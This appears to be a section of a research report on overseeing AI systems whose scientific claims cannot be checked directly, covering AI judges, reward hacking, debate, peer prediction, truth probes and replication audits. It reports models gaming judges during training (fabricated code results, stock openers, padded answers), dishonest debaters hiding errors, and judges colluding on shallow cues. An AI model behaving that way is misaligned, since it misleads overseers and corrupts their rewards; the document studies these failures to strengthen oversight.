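One judge alone gives 20%, so the four extra judges add little. The exact figures depend on how the judges' errors overlap. If two or three judges often err together but the whole panel does not, a correlation of 0.39 gives about 35% instead of 25%. The correlations come from tests of language and of chatbot answers, and they could be higher or lower for empirical claims. But only very low correlations would bring the figure close to 86%.

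Choosing less similar models helps somewhat. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight judges to six frontier ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies, because the weaker judges made more mistakes. An overseer would probably gain more from a judge with different evidence, such as the raw data or the results of an independent experiment, than from another judge reading the same report.

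### The best-rated claim is not as good as its rating

An overseer who can test only one claim in 100 will choose the one with the highest rating. That rating will usually be too high, even if the judge is honest and unbiased, because the top claim usually got there partly on merit and partly through random error in the judge's rating.

Suppose that the ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with the claims' true merit, about the same as between prices and outcomes in the decision market for online experiments. Put both on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* splits merit into a part that the rating predicts and a remainder unrelated to it:

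merit = 0.5 × rating + remainder

The overseer chooses by rating alone, so the chosen claim's remainder averages 0. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the highest of 100 averages 2.51. The expected merit of the best-rated claim is therefore half that, or 1.25.

For example, suppose the claims concern 100 drugs that lower blood pressure by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the judge's forecasts have the same average and spread. The judge will typically forecast about 7 points for the drug it ranks highest, but that drug's expected effect is 4.5 points. The drug also has about an 8% chance of being worse than the average of the 100.

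| Claims rated | Average rating of the top claim | Its expected merit | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 1.93 |

As the pool grows, the chosen claims get better, but the rating overstates their merit by a larger amount. If the overseer knows that the correlation is 0.5, she can correct the forecast by halving its distance from the average. This makes her expectations realistic but does not improve her choice. A perfect judge would find a claim with a merit of 2.51 among 100 candidates, while this judge would need roughly two million candidates to find one as good.

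Real judges can do better or worse than this model predicts. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* tested a simple learned judge that rated short programs by their surface features. As the number of candidates grew, the ratings of the chosen programs kept rising, but their actual performance peaked at around 512 candidates and had fallen to 0.10 out of 1 by 2,048. Choosing programs by running them reached 0.83. The judge's worst errors were concentrated among the programs it rated highest. In another test, language models judged real code with a correlation of only 0.12, yet with 32 candidates they achieved 74% of what a perfect judge would have, because they were good at recognising the best programs. An overseer who plans to keep only the top claims therefore needs to know how accurate the judge is near the top.

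### A test with AI-written data insights

Gan, Mooney and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards*, tried using a model judge to select outputs on a task that resembles scientific work. Their AI system summarised a dataset, drew charts and wrote an "insight" about each chart. The judge then scored the result from 0 to 100 for qualities such as factual correctness, specificity and depth. There was no correct answer to compare the insights with.

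They first chose a judge by comparing ratings made under three sets of instructions with the preferences of four people experienced in data science. The strictest judge agreed best, with a Kendall's τ of 0.55 on the main dataset (on a scale from −1 to 1), which means that the judge and an expert put about 78% of pairs in the same order. But for each judge, the comparison used only five reports per dataset, spread from the judge's lowest-rated to its highest-rated. These are easier to rank than the reports of similar quality that selection has to separate.

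Gan and colleagues then had other model judges discard weak candidates at each stage, and used the freed resources for more runs. When the judges discarded 60% of candidates, the average final score rose from 61.64 to 65.86. When they discarded 80%, leaving one candidate out of five at each stage, the average fell. Gan and colleagues suggest that the judges at the earlier stages did not always apply the same criteria as the final judge, so discarding more candidates also removed more good ones.

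The gain of about four points is on the final judge's own scale. That judge ran on GPT-4.1-nano, whereas the comparison with experts had used GPT-4o. Longer insights also tended to get higher scores. When the four experts compared the top-rated reports from different levels of pruning, they found little difference in quality. Selection seems to have removed some weak reports, but the study doesn't show that it found truer ones.

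### Training a system against a judge

A filter selects among existing claims, whereas training changes which claims the system produces. If the judge rewards a feature unrelated to truth, and the system can produce that feature, training will make it more common. The system's output then stops resembling ordinary papers, so the judge's accuracy on those papers no longer applies.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the overseer's situation, described in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small language model to answer questions in medicine and science. Each question had a rubric listing the points a good answer should contain, and a judge model decided which of those points the answer met. A panel of three stronger models from different companies marked the same answers, but the panel's marks were not used in training.

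Before training, the weaker of two judges, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of rubric points in medicine and 76% in science. During training, the rewards it gave rose sharply while the panel's marks levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues found that all three panel members rejected a growing share of the points the judge had newly begun to credit, from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The judge typically gave credit when an answer met only half of a requirement, implied something without stating it, or only touched on the right topic.

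A stronger judge, which had agreed with the panel on 92% of points, did much better. The share of points it wrongly credited stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. But when strong models compared whole answers without a rubric, they preferred those from the untrained model. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and wordier. A rubric for scientific reports could fail in the same way, for example by rewarding a system for mentioning every standard control even if the controls were inadequate.

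A judge's agreement with experts before training may also be a poor predictor of its value as a source of rewards. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a larger "gold-standard" model. Judges that reasoned before scoring agreed with the gold standard only slightly better than those that did not. But models trained against the non-reasoning judges earned nearly the maximum reward while their gold-standard scores fell, whereas models trained against the best reasoning judges scored highly on both. Inspection showed that these models earned their high scores with outputs that misled the gold-standard judge too, and one of them also did very well on a public benchmark that used a different judge model. So an overseer can't assume that a second, stronger AI judge will catch what the first one missed.

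### When a noisy reward still teaches

Rewards don't have to be accurate for a system to learn from them. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a common training method in which the model writes several answers to the same question and each answer becomes more or less likely depending on whether its reward is above or below the group's average. What matters in their analysis is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, known as Youden's J:

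J = sensitivity − (1 − specificity)

If J is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear. If J is zero, their share doesn't change systematically, and if J is negative, they replace the correct ones. The amount of noise affects how fast the model learns but not where it ends up.

For the judge with an AUC of 0.76, J is 0.69 − 0.31, or 0.38. Suppose 10% of a system's claims are true. The judge accepts 69% of the true claims and 31% of the false ones, which is 35% of all claims. It therefore accepts true claims 34 percentage points more often than average and false claims 4 points less often, so training that rewards acceptance favours the true ones. Used as a filter, the same judge would pass four false claims for every true one. The base rate greatly affects what a filter lets through, but in this theory it does not change the direction of learning.

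Experiments support the theory when the errors are random. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model to write programs and randomly reversed the test results for some groups of answers. With 30% of groups reversed, the rewards were right about as often as a judge with an AUC of 0.76, and the model's average score was about 2 points below the 89 out of 100 it reached with correct rewards. With 40% reversed, the score dropped substantially. In a small check on graduate-level science questions, a model trained with 30% noise did as well as one trained without any, though each result came from a single run.

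Other kinds of error did more damage in the same study. Reversing 10% of individual results or answers, instead of whole groups, lowered the best scores by 3 to 5 points. When a language model replaced the program tests as the judge, the best score was 87 with a large judge and 70 with a small one. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time the model was given a problem, so the random-noise experiments could not simulate a judge that makes the same mistake every time.

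*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes that training generally tolerates noise, and argues that some supposedly wrong answers in an earlier experiment were correct. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the two sides studied different errors. Random reversals mostly slow learning. But when researchers marked a model against wrong answers that it already tended to give, it lost between 1.5 and 9.8 points, depending on how many of the answers were wrong. A judge that makes the same mistakes as the system it rewards is closer to this second case.

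Some apparent learning may not come from the rewards. The survey describes a model whose mathematics score rose by 21 points after training on random rewards, compared with 29 points for correct ones. Most other model families gained little or got worse with random rewards. An overseer who sees a system improve under a noisy judge should therefore check how much it would have improved with random rewards.

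### Why scientific judges may not meet the conditions

The hopeful result requires the judge to keep accepting true claims more often than false ones as the system changes. The system must also produce some true claims at the start, since training can only make them more common. The judge's errors must not depend on anything the system can learn to control.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this last condition by training models on arithmetic with a deliberately faulty checker. Random errors only delayed learning, and so did rejecting correct answers in a certain format, because the model learned to avoid that format. Accepting wrong answers was more dangerous. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to begin with that word and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", the model began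 to write imitation computer code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. Such a collapse could happen even when the checker had accepted very few wrong answers at first, so a low error rate before training is little reassurance.

Judges of empirical claims have many faults of this kind. Suppose a judge relies heavily on whether the p-value is below 0.005, a rule that worked fairly well on published psychology. A system that runs 500 independent analyses of a false hypothesis has a 92% chance of finding at least one p-value that low. If training teaches the system to run many analyses and report only the one with the lowest p-value, the judge will accept false claims about as often as true ones, and J will fall from 0.38 towards zero. Writing style could have a similar effect, since AI reviewers seem to prefer papers written by AI.

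The overseer won't be able to detect this from the average reward. Suppose the judge at first accepts 40% of a system's claims and a quarter of those are false, so 30% of all its claims are both accepted and true. Later the judge accepts 70%, but 60% of those are false. The average reward has risen from 0.40 to 0.70, while the share of claims that are both accepted and true has fallen from 30% to 28%.

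*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that no analysis of the training record alone can reliably detect such a change. The record contains the questions, the system's outputs and the judge's rewards. It would look the same whether every accepted claim was true or many were false, because the judge would give the same rewards in both cases. To find out which, someone has to check a sample of the accepted claims using evidence that did not come from the judge.

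## Oversight methods that do not need the answer

Researchers have proposed several ways to judge or reward an AI system's claims when nobody can check most of them directly. To compare them, suppose an AI system analyses a 12-week trial and reports that a Mediterranean-style diet lowers depression scores by two points on a 27-point questionnaire. The participants filled in the questionnaire themselves and knew which diet they were on, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected to. Scientists disagree about the claim, and nobody has run a trial that separates the effect of the diet from that of expectation.

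### Two debaters and a weaker judge

In AI debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, a judge who may know much less than either picks the winner, and training rewards the winning system. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. One debater would defend the diet claim and the other would attack its weakest step, perhaps the assumption that people who dropped out didn't affect the result. The defender would support that step with further claims, and the attacker would pick the weakest of those. Eventually they would be arguing about something small enough for the judge to check, such as whether a table lists 14 dropouts or 41.

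Debate assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A debater arguing for a false conclusion has to defend every step that leads to it, while the opponent only needs to show that one step is wrong.

Experiments on debate in 2024 gave mixed results, which Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) summarise in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Debate helped when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see, but helped little or not at all when the judge could see everything. This suggests that, for the diet claim, debate would be most useful for bringing out facts buried in the records, such as that the trial had originally registered a different main outcome.

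Human judges have since done somewhat better with debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after. Among people who instead questioned a single AI adviser arguing for one of the two answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group happened to start lower, so it had more room to improve. Judging from the percentages, the debate group seems to have had 92 judges and the adviser group 80, so the difference between their final scores could be chance. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

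An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), used disputed claims about COVID-19, which are closer to the diet example. People's final judgements correlated with the truth at 0.41 after a debate and 0.20 after hearing from a single adviser. But both studies needed claims with known answers to score the judges, so neither shows how debate performs when experts are unsure.

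AI judges benefit less consistently from debate and critique. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems and found that a critic helped the judge in three. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

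Machine forecasts of replication have been only modestly accurate so far, so an overseer can't assume that an AI critic would have this advantage on the diet claim. She would first need to test the critic on claims with known replication outcomes.

Debate can also make training safer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model in mathematics against a weaker AI judge, with and without a critic. Without a critic, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%. However, the critic needed a word limit. In early runs without one, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length.

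Most studies of debate record only whether the judge reached the right verdict, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws*. A judge who rejected the diet claim because the report was badly written would score the same as one who noticed the problem of expectation. The overseer could not tell from the first judge's success how that judge would handle a well-written report with the same flaw.

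### When the debate ends in an experiment nobody has run

In the diet debate, the defender says that the diet lowered the scores, and the attacker says that the participants' expectations did. The debate probably won't reach a fact the judge can check, such as a number in a table. Only a trial with an equally convincing comparison diet could settle the question, and neither debater knows how that trial would turn out. The judge has to pick the guess that sounds more plausible, so training would reward debaters for sounding plausible.

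A dishonest debater can also create this situation on purpose. Suppose the defender splits the analysis into ten technical steps, one of which is wrong, and neither side can work out which. The attacker knows the argument fails but has to pick one step to challenge, and will usually pick a sound one and lose. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose in early experiments with debate.

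Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate, in which a prover breaks a claim into smaller ones and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a smaller claim, says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and breaks the claim down further. This continues until a human judges the last, simplest claim. The prover earns rewards for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors.

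In the ten-step example, the estimator can give each step a 90% chance of being right and still reject the argument as a whole. The prover can't locate the mistake either, and so can't point to a badly wrong probability. Hiding the mistake therefore gains the prover almost nothing.

The drawback of this protection is that an honest prover can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the smaller claims can't easily overturn the conclusion. A chain of ten steps that must all be right is much less stable than a conclusion backed by many separate studies. A new claim from an AI system often rests on one dataset and one analysis, which is closer to a chain, so some true claims would be rejected.

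*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improves on this design by letting the opponent object when an argument is too fragile. Suppose the two sides have 30 trials of the diet and agree to accept the claim if most of them are sound and support it. The prover says 20 qualify. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 15 do, so at least 5 of her 20 are bad. An opponent who checks one of the 20 at random has at least a 25% chance of finding a bad one, and after 11 independent checks the chance is at least about 96%. If she had said that 16 of the 30 qualified, a single bad trial would overturn the majority, and the opponent could reject the argument as too fragile.

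Li and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy for both sides on every question, but the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. Neither paper tested its protocol with real models.

The guarantee may not help with the diet because of publication bias. If journals favour positive diet trials, most published trials could support the diet even if it does nothing. All of them could also share the problem of expectation. The opponent could check every trial, find no lie and still lose the debate, because the rule that both sides accepted was a poor test of the claim.

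The missing experiment is also still a problem. The theory treats the human's answer at the last step as correct, and an honest prover must know whether each smaller claim it relies on is true. If nobody knows whether expectation explains the lower scores, the estimator can keep the prover's average reward low, and the overseer would not accept the claim. That outcome is safe, but the overseer learns only that the existing evidence doesn't settle the question.

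### Paying judges to predict each other

Peer prediction rewards a judge when her answer helps predict what other judges will say. In slides for a talk, Qiu, Carroll and Allen illustrate the idea with a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is four, though the obvious one is three. Someone who knows this can guess that many people will say three, while someone who thinks the answer is three has no reason to expect four. An observer who knows no geometry could therefore identify the better-informed person by asking each to predict the other's answer.

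Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply a more general version to language models. Suppose Ann and Ben each judge the diet claim. An estimator, which can be a small language model, states how likely Ben's answer is before and after seeing Ann's. Ann's payment is

payment = ln P(Ben's answer, given Ann's answer) − ln P(Ben's answer)

Suppose half of all claims like this one are true, Ann and Ben each judge 80% of them correctly, and their errors are independent. Before seeing Ann's answer, the estimator gives a 50% chance that Ben will say the diet works. If Ann says it works, the chance rises to 68%, because Ben agrees with her when both are right (0.8 × 0.8) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2). The last column shows what Ann can expect if she believes the diet works.

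| Ann's answer | Payment if Ben says it works | Payment if Ben says it doesn't | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works | +0.31 | −0.45 | +0.07 |
| It doesn't work | −0.45 | +0.31 | −0.21 |

Honesty is rewarded if Ben is honest too, even though nobody knows whether the diet works. The reward is smaller when the evidence is noisier. If each judge were right only 69% of the time, like the example judge with an AUC of 0.76, an honest answer would earn 0.01 on average, so Ann might not bother to read the trial.

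Qiu and colleagues tested the method on questions from 85 subject areas. They first trained a model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers that scored highly on peer prediction. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the estimator was about one-sixtieth of the model's size. A judge that simply rated the answers did less well, despite being about 50 times larger than the estimator. Four copies of one model supplied the answers and only one was told to deceive, so a deceptive answer usually differed from the others. The experiment didn't test what happens when most participants make the same mistake.

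In that case, the payments reward the wrong behavior. Suppose Ann and Ben stop reading the trials and say that a diet works whenever the p-value is below 0.005, as it is for half the claims. They then always agree, and once the estimator has learned this pattern, each earns ln(1/0.5), or 0.69, on every claim, about ten times what they earned by judging honestly.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this weakness is general. When judges can observe something easy to check but irrelevant, such as the length of a student's essay, no payment rule based only on their reports can guarantee that honest, careful judging pays best. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty earns the highest payments under their rule, but they assume that each participant has only one private answer to report, which rules out reporting an easier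 observation instead. They also leave collusion largely unsolved.

AI judges may give the same wrong answers without colluding, because they already share errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that when small language models estimated unfamiliar quantities, the correlation between two models' average errors on the same questions was 0.83, or about 0.65 with measures less affected by extreme values. If all the judges have read the same enthusiastic articles about diet and mood, peer prediction will reward them for repeating what the articles say.

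### Training on easy claims and checking for consistency

An AI system may have read thousands of diet studies and contain better information about the claim than it includes in its report. Easy-to-hard generalisation trains a model on claims with known answers, in the hope that it will then answer the diet question honestly too. Consistency methods need no known answers. Because "the diet lowers depression scores" and "the diet does not lower depression scores" can't both be true, these methods look for a pattern inside the model that marks one as true and the other as false.

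Researchers often look for this pattern with a linear probe, a simple formula that turns the model's internal activity into a score. In easy-to-hard training, they fit the formula to claims with known answers. In a consistency method, they choose the formula so that the "yes" and "no" versions of each claim get opposite scores that are far apart.

Many features besides truth could produce such a pattern. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of method on language models from 2024 in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme. When political statements could be sorted by either truth or political leaning, most methods sorted them by leaning, even when the prompt was about truth. With online comments, most methods picked up whether a comment was toxic, although the prompt was about something else.

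For health claims, the misleading feature might be whether a claim sounds like standard medical advice. Much standard advice is right, so a probe that had learned this feature could score well on settled claims. But it would also classify the diet claim as true, whatever the trial had found, because eating more vegetables sounds like standard advice.

Canavan and colleagues also varied the proportions of good and bad examples. They tested the consistency methods on a realistic task, telling safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. The methods did poorly even when half of the training examples were safe, partly because they picked up features such as length. They often did worse when nearly all of the examples were safe. An overseer could face a similar imbalance if only a small share of an AI system's claims are true.

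The third test is the most relevant to a disputed claim. It mixed solutions to mathematics problems with statements of political values, which have no factual answer. A good method should have given the political statements middling scores, but many methods gave them scores at least as confident as those for the mathematics. One classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. The evidence on the diet may be inconclusive, and a method that tends toward firm verdicts is likely to hide this.

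Combining several probes, or combining easy examples with a consistency method, sometimes helped. No method did well on all three challenges, though newer models might give different results. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people want these methods for questions where they have no answers to test them against.

Even a perfect method of this kind would reveal only what the model believes. If the published trials are biased, an honest model that learned from them could consistently believe that the diet works and still be wrong.

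### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Some questions about the diet cross several fields, so no single expert can answer them, but a specialist may be able to rule out one answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from these judgements.

Suppose an overseer has several hundred diet trials in which depression scores fell. For each trial, an AI system picks the main reason for the fall from four options: nutrients, weight loss, social contact at cooking classes, or expectation. The overseer picks one of four specialists at random and asks only whether the main reason lies in their field. An expert on weight loss might say no because nobody's weight changed.

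If K is the number of options and q is the share of ruled-out answers that the system avoided, its estimated accuracy is

accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

The formula works because when the system is wrong, there is a 1/(K − 1) chance that it chose the answer the specialist ruled out. If the system picked the ruled-out answer in 10% of trials with four options, it was wrong in about 30% of them. The formula gives the corresponding accuracy, 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

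Ruling out one answer gives the overseer less information than learning the correct one, so the overseer needs more ruled-out answers. Yin and colleagues show that matching the precision of one correct label takes 1 + (K − 2)/accuracy ruled-out answers, where K is the number of answer options. With four options and 70% accuracy, that is about 3.9 per correct label, so matching 300 correct labels takes about 1,160 ruled-out answers. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, which is roughly the situation in their test on Japanese company reports, matching one correct label takes 71.

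On a set of medical abstracts, the accuracy estimated from ruled-out answers was 68.8%, compared with 70.4% from correct labels. Yin and colleagues also used the ruled-out answers to guide an automatic search for better AI agents, and the agents it found beat several designed by hand. But the specialists were simulated, and their "no" answers contained no mistakes because the team created them from the known correct answers.

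The formula magnifies specialists' mistakes. Suppose the system is right 70% of the time, but 5% of the ruled-out answers are correct. The system then picks the ruled-out answer in 13% of trials instead of 10%, and its estimated accuracy falls to 61%. Specialists could easily err this often, because a trial can rarely exclude expectation as a cause.

The method also assumes that exactly one option is right. If weight loss and social contact each lowered the scores a little, there is no single correct label. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover ambiguous answers. The method estimates a system's average accuracy over many questions, so the overseer can't use it to determine whether this particular diet works.

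### Replicating a random share of claims

The overseer can also obtain the answer for a few claims and tell the system that any claim might be checked. Gao and colleagues studied this approach for students who grade each other's essays. A teaching assistant regrades a few essays chosen at random. Students earn more on those essays if their grades agree with the assistant's, and they get a fixed payment for the rest. Honest grading is the best strategy whatever the other students do. This scheme also needs fewer checks than combining the assistant's grades with any of the peer prediction rules that Gao and colleagues examined.

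The same idea can apply to a system that produces claims. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 for each claim it submits and nothing if it stays silent. The overseer replicates a random share of the claims and subtracts a penalty for each one that fails:

average reward = 1 − share audited × chance of failing × penalty

Suppose a false claim fails to replicate 97.5% of the time, and a true one fails 10% of the time because the replications have 90% power. The overseer wants the system to submit only claims it considers more likely true than false. The penalty should therefore bring the average reward to zero for a claim with a 50% chance of being true, which would fail 53.75% of the time. The table uses an illustrative cost of $50,000 per replication of a diet trial.

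| Share audited | Replications per 1,000 claims | Cost | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | $0.5 million | 186 |
| 2% | 20 | $1 million | 93 |
| 5% | 50 | $2.5 million | 37 |
| 10% | 100 | $5 million | 19 |

A smaller penalty would still discourage claims that the system knows to be false, but not claims that are probably false. For example, with 2% of claims audited and a penalty of 52, the system would gain on average by submitting a claim with a one-in-ten chance of being true.

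If the system's developer pays the penalties, the overseer can cut audits only as far as the developer can afford larger penalties. If a company could lose at most 20 times what it is paid for a claim, the overseer would have to audit at least 9.3% of its claims.

Noise in the replications weakens the incentive. With 90% power, a claim the system knows to be true gains 0.81 on average and one it knows to be false loses 0.81, whatever share the overseer audits. With 65% power, as in the earlier example of a small effect and 545 participants, the average gain or loss under the right penalty is 0.47, and with 25% power it is only 0.13. It may therefore be better to spend money on larger replications than on more of them.

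Audits are harder to use in training. With 2% of claims audited, a false claim brings a penalty about once in 50 submissions, and the system gets the same reward the other 49 times. The results would also come too late for most training. Audits would probably be more practical for checking and retraining a faster judge, or for deciding whether to keep using the system.

Some claims are impossible or too expensive to replicate. Giving them the usual reward without any risk of an audit gives the system an incentive to produce more of them, so the overseer would have to reward them less or not at all. She could audit doubtful claims more often, as in a decision market, as long as every rewarded claim has some chance of being audited and she adjusts the penalties to match that chance.

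An audit can also repeat the original mistake. If participants in the replication also know which diet they are on, expectation will lower their scores again, and the false claim will pass. The overseer should therefore pay for a trial that tests the claim differently, in this case by using a comparison diet that participants find equally convincing. This would probably cost more than a close replication, but it would provide the evidence the debate lacked.

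### Science as a model for training

Some researchers draw hope for scalable oversight from the history of science. Scientists could not ethically run a trial that assigned people to smoke for decades, but they firmly concluded that smoking causes lung cancer by combining many kinds of evidence. If human institutions can find truths that nobody could verify at the start, perhaps developers can train AI systems through similar institutions. Debate resembles scientific criticism, peer prediction resembles peer review, and audits resemble replication.

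The comparison supports using several methods together. Criticism works better when critics can point to new data, and reviewers are less likely to settle on an irrelevant shared standard if experiments sometimes prove them wrong. Even a few audits might therefore improve the other methods, though the debate and peer prediction experiments described here did not test this.

But science does not reliably get each individual claim right. Journals reward results that impress editors and reviewers, and only about half of the papers that SCORE tested replicated. Scientists have often needed decades to sort true findings from false ones, and some false ones are presumably still in textbooks.

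Science also depends on good faith. Many researchers report disappointing results and share their data because they care about the question, even when they could get away with not doing so. A developer can't take such motives for granted in an AI system, because training shapes what the system tends to do. If training rewards convincing reports over true ones, it may weaken whatever honesty the system started with.

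The pressure is also much stronger on a model in training than on a scientist. A scientist might publish a few papers a year, and colleagues who try to build on a false one may eventually expose it. A model can produce thousands of reports in a day and receive a reward for each within hours, before anyone has tried to use any of them.
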